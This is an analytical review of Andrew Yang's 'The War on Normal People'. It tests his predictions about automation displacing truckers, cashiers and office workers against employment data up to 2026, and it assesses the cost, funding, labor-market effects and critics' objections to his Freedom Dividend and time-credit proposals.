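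These results contradict Yang's claim that truck drivers "do not see it coming". He relied on a 2017 survey in which drivers were almost uniformly unconcerned. *'Creative destruction' and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), in the trucking magazine Land Line, replied that truckers were well aware of the danger and that each announcement from Tesla or Daimler reminded them of it.

Yang expects the surprise to lead to violence. About 350,000 truckers own or lease their own trucks, and many are former soldiers. Yang told an interviewer that a man who has borrowed tens of thousands of dollars for a truck, and finds that it cannot compete with a driverless truck that never stops, might gather 30 others with their trucks and guns and drive to the state capitol. In the book, he imagines the protest growing into a national revolt. According to the Free Beacon's review, the revolt leads to riots,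 a white nationalist party and the secession of California, and Yang calls the scenario "depressingly plausible".

The first step in Yang's account of a truckers' revolt is more plausible than the last. Truckers can block highways, and an owner with a loan cannot leave the trade as easily as an employee can. But the revolt depends on large numbers of drivers losing their livelihoods at about the same time. If young people stop entering the trade and older drivers retire, trucking could lose a great many jobs without putting that many drivers out of work at once. Yang himself describes the change as happening in gradual stages, which also makes a sudden revolt less likely.

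### Shops and restaurants

Yang predicted that new technology would displace cashiers and fast-food workers "within the span of a few short years", and that the next recession would close stores and malls. The prediction looked reasonable at the time. Fortune (2017) reported that the country had 3.5 million cashiers, making them its second-largest occupation. Macy's was then cutting 10,000 jobs, and Amazon had introduced a grocery store with no checkout line.

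Mall closures are ambiguous evidence of automation. When customers order online, a website takes over part of the sales clerk's job, but somebody still packs the order and delivers it. Those jobs may be based at a warehouse two counties away, too far for a clerk who cannot move. Mall closures therefore support Yang's worry about places losing jobs better than his claim that machines are making workers unnecessary.

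The broad employment figures don't show a collapse. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that private employment outside the main white-collar industries, a category that includes shops and restaurants, had grown by 4.1 percent since November 2022. The number of cashiers could still have fallen, but that growth makes mass displacement unlikely across retail and food service, which by Yang's count employed more than 27 million people.

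### Call centers and offices

Office work has gone more the way Yang expected. The executive who told him that her call center software would produce a "lost generation" of workers was right at least about the direction of employment. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported from Phoenix, which WBUR's *AI could decimate Phoenix's white-collar job market* (2026) calls the country's call-center capital. According to the article, which MishTalk's *AI Decimates Careers that Were Once a Sure Path to Middle Class* quotes at length, about 16.5 million Americans worked in office and administrative support, down from around 18 million at the end of 2019. That is a fall of about 8 percent. The book's figure of 22 million probably comes from a different survey, so comparing it with the Journal's figure would exaggerate the loss.

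The number of customer-service representatives in metropolitan Phoenix fell 26 percent over the latest four years of data. Geoff McGehee, 54, helped Sears Home Services bring AI into its customer service before the company laid him off. "I was literally digging my own grave," he told the Journal. He has since applied for hundreds of office jobs without success and taken a bartending course.

AI is only one cause of the job losses. Companies have been moving back-office work abroad for decades, and one worker the Journal interviewed lost her test-grading job to people in India. The telecommunications company Lumen cut staff as it relied more on AI, but its customers were also giving up their landlines.

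Productivity figures don't show whether automation caused the decline in white-collar jobs. Axios reports that employment in the main white-collar industries had fallen 1.9 percent from its peak in November 2022, although these industries had added an average of 569,000 jobs a year in the 2010s. Their output kept growing, and the economist Gad Levanon credits them with much of the country's recent productivity growth. Automation should produce more output from fewer people, but moving low-paid call-center work to India can have the same effect, as imports did in the factory figures.

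Still, the job losses are concentrated where Yang expected them. The economist Nela Richardson told Fortune (2026) that most of the decline in knowledge industries had come in support roles, while the people who "think for a living" had mostly been spared.

Young workers may be an exception. Salman cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found falling employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI. He suggests that some of the decline may come from young people avoiding those occupations, as they avoided trucking. If he is right, the decline overstates how many young workers employers have replaced or turned away.

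Yang's book also included professionals. Miessler notes his examples of the stock exchange floor, where the number of traders had fallen from 5,500 to fewer than 400, and of Kensho, software that took minutes to produce a report that would take an educated person 40 hours. By 2026 professionals had become his main concern. That February he predicted that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs to AI within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest (Fore, 2026, *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*).

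In November he added media and the arts. International Business Times' *Former Democratic Presidential Candidate Makes Bombshell Claims About Dangers Of AI* (2026) reported this alongside an analysis by the economist Joseph Politano, who linked the loss of 200,000 creative jobs in four years to AI. Frey and Osborne had put most arts and media work in their low-risk group because they thought computers would struggle with creativity. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) argue that language models and other advances have since reduced the technical obstacles those scores depended on. The old exposure figures may therefore have been too high for restaurant servers and too low for illustrators.

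### Whether new work replaces the old

Call centers also illustrate the main objection to Yang, that new jobs replace those lost to machines or imports. Factory employment fell 26 percent between 2000 and 2019, according to the Journal, while the number of full-time customer-service representatives grew 32 percent. These customer-service jobs needed little training, generally paid better than work in shops or fast food, and gave people a start toward careers such as sales.

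Yang replies that this time will be worse, and Baisier quotes his claim that the "speed, breadth, impact, and nature" of the changes exceed anything before them. Yang also disputes the comforting account of industrialization, which brought riots and labor unions before it brought general prosperity. According to Land Line, the consulting firm Bain similarly predicted that automation could eliminate 20 to 25 percent of current jobs by the end of the 2020s, but that is also a forecast and doesn't confirm Yang's.

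His better reply is that the new jobs must suit the displaced workers and be near their homes. The growth of call centers met only part of this test. An unemployed machinist could have learned the work, but a job in Phoenix was no use to him if he could not leave Youngstown. McGehee's search suggests that the test will be no easier to meet for office workers. The Journal also reports that office-support jobs are disappearing faster than factories are adding jobs, and that laid-off clerks can rarely move straight into the new blue-collar work.

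The Axios figures show that by early 2026 the rest of the private sector had gained many more jobs than offices had lost, so the office losses had not become a general loss of work.

The decline is also slower than Yang's latest forecast requires. Office-support jobs fell by 1.5 million in a little over six years, or about 20,000 a month. Monthly losses would have to be more than five times as high for even 2 million white-collar workers to lose their jobs within 18 months, as Yang predicted in February. The comparison is rough because the 20,000 is a net figure, which leaves out layoffs offset by hiring elsewhere, and because offshoring caused part of the decline.

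Employers have also overestimated how quickly AI would reduce their workforces. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 percent of employers surveyed in 2025 expected a reduction, but only 14 percent reported one a year later. Now 39 percent expect a reduction in the coming year.

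## The proposals and how reviewers judged them

Yang's main remedy in the book is the Freedom Dividend, which would pay $12,000 a year to Americans aged 18 to 64 and rise with inflation. He chose a figure just above the official poverty line, then $11,770 for a person living alone. He writes that the payment would replace the vast majority of existing welfare programs. Changing the dividend would take a constitutional supermajority, according to a passage that Quotewise reproduces.

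His presidential campaign later changed the plan. Yang2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* extends the payment to all citizens over 18, including retirees, and lets people on welfare choose between their current benefits and the cash. CBS reported that Yang told a supporter in New Hampshire that people could take the dividend on top of Social Security, Medicare and housing assistance, but not on top of food stamps or help with heating bills. Much of the published criticism concerns this later version.

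### What it would cost

About 200 million Americans were between 18 and 64, so the book's version would cost roughly $2.4 trillion a year before any savings. Yang estimates the cost at $1.3 trillion on top of existing welfare programs. Felix Haas, who reviewed the book for World Literature Today, notes that the whole federal budget was then just over $4 trillion.

The $1.3 trillion figure is probably too low. It is correct only if the dividend replaces $1.1 trillion of existing benefits, but the campaign put spending on "welfare programs, food stamps, disability and the like" at only $500 billion to $600 billion. That would make the extra cost at least $1.8 trillion.

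Yang would raise most of the money with a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT). Suppose a sawmill sells wood for $100 to a carpenter, who sells a table for $300 to a shop, which sells it for $500. Each business pays 10 percent of the value it added, so the government collects $10, $20 and $20, which adds up to a tenth of the final price. Yang likes the tax because a company cannot avoid it by hiding its profits, and he writes that large companies such as Amazon would pay the most. But Amazon would pass much of the tax on to its customers.

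In Eliason's extracts, Yang claims that a VAT at half the average European rate could pay for a basic income for all American adults. The tax would fall far short, because raising $2.4 trillion at 10 percent would require $24 trillion of taxable sales, and the entire economy was worth about $19 trillion. The campaign's estimate of $800 billion is more realistic, since it implies $8 trillion of taxed purchases, which allows for the campaign's plan to exempt groceries and clothing.

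The campaign listed other sources of money.

| Source of funding | Campaign's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Existing benefits | $500–600 billion |
| Savings on health care, prisons and homelessness | $100–200 billion |
| VAT | $800 billion |
| Tax revenue from a larger economy | $800–900 billion |
| Taxes on top earners, financial trades and carbon | the remainder |

The estimate for existing benefits is too high because it includes disability payments. The campaign promised that people on Social Security Disability Insurance could keep those payments and also take the dividend.

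Kyle Pomerleau of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, examined the campaign version in 2019. He put its gross cost at $2.8 trillion a year and estimated that Yang's proposals would fund a little less than half of it. He calculated that Yang would have to cut the dividend to $750 a month and raise the VAT to 22 percent to make the plan pay for itself. The book's version costs less because it leaves out retirees, but it depends more heavily on the VAT.

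### The promise of growth

Yang relies on economic growth to fill much of the gap. He cites a 2017 study for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in which the economists Michalis Nikiforos, Marshall Steinbaum and Gennaro Zezza modeled a payment of $12,000 a year to every adult. Yang reports that the economy would grow by 12.56 to 13.10 percent, or about $2.5 trillion, by 2025. OnTheIssues, a site that catalogs politicians' positions, summarizes his argument as "UBI costs $1.3 trillion, but grows economy by $2.5 trillion."

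The government would collect only part of the extra output in taxes. Federal taxes were about 17 percent of national income in those years. At that rate, $2.5 trillion of growth would raise about $425 billion, half of what the campaign expected.

A more serious problem is that the economists got these large gains by assuming the government would borrow the money. Borrowing lets the government give people more to spend without taxing anyone, and if the economy has idle workers and factories, businesses respond by producing more. When the economists assumed that taxes on households would pay for the dividend, the gain vanished in their basic model and was small in a version where poor households spend more of each extra dollar than rich ones.

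Yang proposes to fund the dividend with a tax, so he cannot count the growth that comes from borrowing. He also relies on the tax to answer worries about inflation, saying that the plan mostly uses money already in the economy. This answer is reasonable, but it applies only to a version of the dividend that produces little growth.

### Who would gain

If businesses pass the whole VAT on to customers, each recipient gains $12,000 a year, minus any benefits they give up and a tenth of what they spend on taxed goods. Someone who gives up no benefits breaks even at $120,000 of taxed spending a year, because the VAT on that amount is $12,000.

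Yang compares a billionaire who spends $10 million a year with a single mother who pays about $2,500 in VAT, but he leaves out any benefits she might lose. In *There is no policy proposal more progressive than Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend*, Santens, who campaigns for basic income, describes Anna, a single mother who receives $336 a month in cash welfare and $247 in food stamps. He calculates that she would gain $417 a month by switching to the dividend, but he leaves out the VAT. The table combines the two examples, assuming that Anna spends as much as Yang's single mother. The last row shows someone who keeps benefits worth more than the dividend, as the campaign version allows.

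| Person | Dividend | Benefits given up | VAT paid | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire | $12,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | –$988,000 |
| Single mother without benefits | $12,000 | $0 | $2,500 | +$9,500 |
| Anna | $12,000 | $6,996 | $2,500 | +$2,504 |
| Person who keeps larger benefits | $0 | $0 | $2,500 | –$2,500 |

Anna still gains money, and she would no longer lose her benefits if she found a better job. But she gains about a quarter as much as the mother who had no benefits to lose, and would break even at about $50,000 of taxed spending. The person in the last row loses money unless the government raises benefits along with prices. Retirees have a similar problem in the book's version because they would pay the VAT without receiving the dividend, although Social Security payments rise with inflation.

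Yang replies that businesses would absorb part of the tax and that the poor spend much of their money on exempt goods. Both would reduce the losses, but exemptions also lower the revenue for the dividend.

### Whether people would keep working

Yang argues that $12,000 a year is too little to make people stop working. It equals the annual income from $300,000 of savings at 4 percent, and he has never heard of anyone who saved that much and then quit. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, agreed in his New York Times review of the book. *Two books on universal basic income* (2018) reprints passages in which he writes that the money would not buy a comfortable life even in the cheapest parts of the country.

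Yang's evidence supports his plan less than he thinks, because most of his examples differ from it. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil earnings since 1982, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year. The Freedom Dividend would pay that much in one or two months, so people might respond differently to it even if Alaskans work as much as ever.

The payments in Dauphin, a Canadian town of 13,000, were closer in size to those Yang proposes. For four years from 1974, about 1,000 families there received monthly checks that brought them up to the poverty line. The economist Evelyn Forget analyzed the records decades later and found that only new mothers and teenagers worked substantially less. More students finished high school, and hospital visits fell by 8.5 percent. But the checks went to poor families and shrank as they earned more, while Yang would pay everyone the same amount.

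Yang also mentions American experiments from the same period. In New Jersey, men worked one hour less a week and women five hours less. Hours fell more in Denver and Seattle, by about 9 percent for men and 20 percent for wives, according to a recorded reading of the chapter by MIKEMAZZONE. Yang notes that scholars later questioned those figures because participants had reported their own hours. Even so, the results in his book do not fit the campaign's claim that only new mothers and students work less.

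A much better test began two years after the book came out. Yang had praised Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for funding a small cash pilot in Oakland that was supposed to lead to a larger trial. The research group now called OpenResearch ran the larger trial. It randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

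Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, reported the study under the headline "Bad News for Universal Basic Income."

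The results weaken Yang's claim that work would hardly change, but the effect was modest. Recipients lost about $1 of other income for every $8 they received and reduced their hours by the equivalent of eight or nine working days a year. If all 200 million people in Yang's plan reacted the same way, about 4 million would leave the labor force, whereas he promises more than 4 million additional workers. This comparison is rough because older and richer people might react less.

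Yang also calls basic income "perhaps the greatest catalyst to human creativity we have ever seen" and expects it to produce endless new businesses. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers found no clear overall increase in the number who did. Improvements in stress and mental health faded after the first year.

The trial could not test Yang's argument about whole communities because it paid only a few people in each place. He imagines a Missouri town of 5,000 people where the dividend adds $60 million a year in spending, enough to make opening a bakery a sensible risk. If each resident also paid $2,500 in VAT, the town would gain $47.5 million before subtracting lost benefits, which is still a lot of money for local shops.

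Newer research is mixed. In Germany, 122 people who received 1,200 euros a month for three years worked as many hours as a comparison group, according to results published in 2025. The group was small, and all its members lived alone. Yang was hopeful about a 12-year trial in Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly. In its early results, people moved from wage work into their own small businesses without working less overall. These results are weak evidence about the United States, because many poor Kenyans have profitable business ideas but no money to start them. In *'Give People Money' and 'The War on Normal People' Review*, Glaeser accepts that cash works well against poverty in developing countries but doubts that it solves joblessness in a rich country.

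### Time credits and human capitalism

"Money is easy; people are hard," Yang writes, and he proposes a new currency to give people without jobs something useful to do.

Yang's example is Ted, a 49-year-old trucker in Oklahoma who loses his job to automation in 2026. The dividend covers his basic expenses, but he spends his days drinking and watching television. Then he gets a phone alert that a neighbor, Annie, needs help changing a propane tank. He changes it, they talk for a while, and he receives 100 social credits. Ted starts doing such jobs once or twice a day and eventually spends some of his credits on a fishing trip.

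Yang based this on time banking, which the law professor Edgar Cahn developed in the United States. As Cahn explains in *The Time Bank Solution*, an hour spent helping someone earns one credit, which buys an hour of help from someone else. Yang reports that members of a time bank in Brattleboro, Vermont, exchanged 64,000 hours of work over eight years. This is impressive for a volunteer group, but it equals only about four full-time jobs.

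In Yang's version, the government would issue the credits and decide what earns them, and people could exchange them for goods as well as favors. He believes this would encourage billions of dollars' worth of useful activity at much lower cost. But someone has to pay for Ted's fishing trip, and the program becomes expensive if credits buy valuable things. If they don't, people like Ted may lose interest in earning them.

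A government jobs program would offer more structure, but Yang considers it too expensive. He points out that the Peace Corps spends about $56,000 a year on each volunteer and needs more than 1,000 employees to support 7,200 volunteers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because sending people abroad costs more than employing them near home.

The credits are part of Yang's human capitalism, which has three principles: humanity matters more than money, the unit of an economy is each person, not each dollar, and markets exist to serve common goals and values. Yang would therefore judge the economy less by gross domestic product, the value of everything it produces, and more by measures such as mental health, childhood success, engagement with work and freedom from substance abuse. These measures would reveal damage that gross domestic product misses, but they would not show policymakers what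 to do when a policy improves one and worsens another.

Yang also favors single-payer health care, partly because insurance tied to jobs "discourages businesses from hiring," a line quoted in Goodreads' *The War on Normal People Quotes*. He wants doctors to receive flat salaries instead of fees for each service, and schools to teach more practical skills, such as managing money and handling conflict. Private universities with endowments above $5 billion would lose their tax exemption unless they spent all of the previous year's endowment income on education, student support or domestic expansion.

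Yang would raise the president's salary from $400,000 to $4 million but ban former presidents from giving paid speeches or sitting on boards. He would also send a company's chief executive and largest individual shareholder to jail for a month for every $100 million in federal fines or bailouts. A $5 billion fine would mean more than four years in jail, even for a shareholder who knew nothing about the offense.

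### What reviewers objected to

Several reviewers preferred Yang's account of the problem to his solutions. Kirkus Reviews (2018) called the book "longer on description than prescription." Publishers Weekly (2018) found his warnings plausible but thought a basic income stood little chance in a polarized country. It also thought that utopian proposals made the warnings easier to dismiss.

Yang responds that the idea of a basic income was once mainstream. The House of Representatives passed President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income in 1970, but it stalled in the Senate. The plan covered only poor families, however, so it is weak evidence that Congress would pay everyone. Yang also chose the name "freedom dividend" with conservatives in mind. In a passage from his later book *Forward*, which Betts reproduces in *universal basic income*, he recalls that a polling firm tested several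 names and that this was the one conservatives liked as much as Democrats did.

Reich was more optimistic and thought some form of basic income seemed inevitable. He liked the idea that a guaranteed income would let workers refuse bad jobs, forcing employers to offer better pay and conditions. But in the extracts collected by Book Marks, he complained that Yang did not explain how to redistribute money from the increasingly rich owners of robots to everyone else. Yang's answer is the VAT, but it taxes spending, so an owner who saves most of his income would pay little.

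*Andrew Yang's Curious Plans* (2019), in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, warns that a country could have a basic income and still leave most people living just above the poverty line. It argues that making them equal citizens would require the political system to do much more than send checks.

Glaeser, a Harvard economist, shares Yang's concern about jobs but thinks a basic income would make the problem worse. He thinks joblessness itself causes much misery, and calls a future in which two-thirds of Americans live off a basic income a horror. He would rather encourage hiring and work. The OpenResearch results support his claim that cash reduces work, but a fall of 2 percentage points is far from the future he fears. That future would require the mass job losses Yang predicts, and then people would need an income whether or not it discouraged work.

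The Washington Free Beacon's reviewer complains instead that Yang wants to pay off normal people because he fears they will revolt. The reviewer considers this paternalistic and sees time credits as a step toward a government that scores its citizens' behavior. This criticism fits the credits much better than the $1,000 dividend, because people could spend the dividend however they liked, while officials would decide which activities earned credits. Yang suggests rewarding even physical fitness. In the chapter that MIKEMAZZONE recorded, Yang argues that a basic income needs no new bureaucracy and compares it to the dividends a company pays its shareholders, because citizens own the country.

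Widerquist calls the plan a good start but wants it to be larger. He objects that $12,000 does too little for single parents and their children, the poorest group in the country. When the poverty line was $11,770 for a single person, it was about $20,000 for a parent with two children, so a parent with no other income would remain far below it. Yang told him that he had chosen the plan because he needed one that had already been costed, and that he was open to doing much more. In August 2026, Yang proposed a payment of $15,000 for families, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026).
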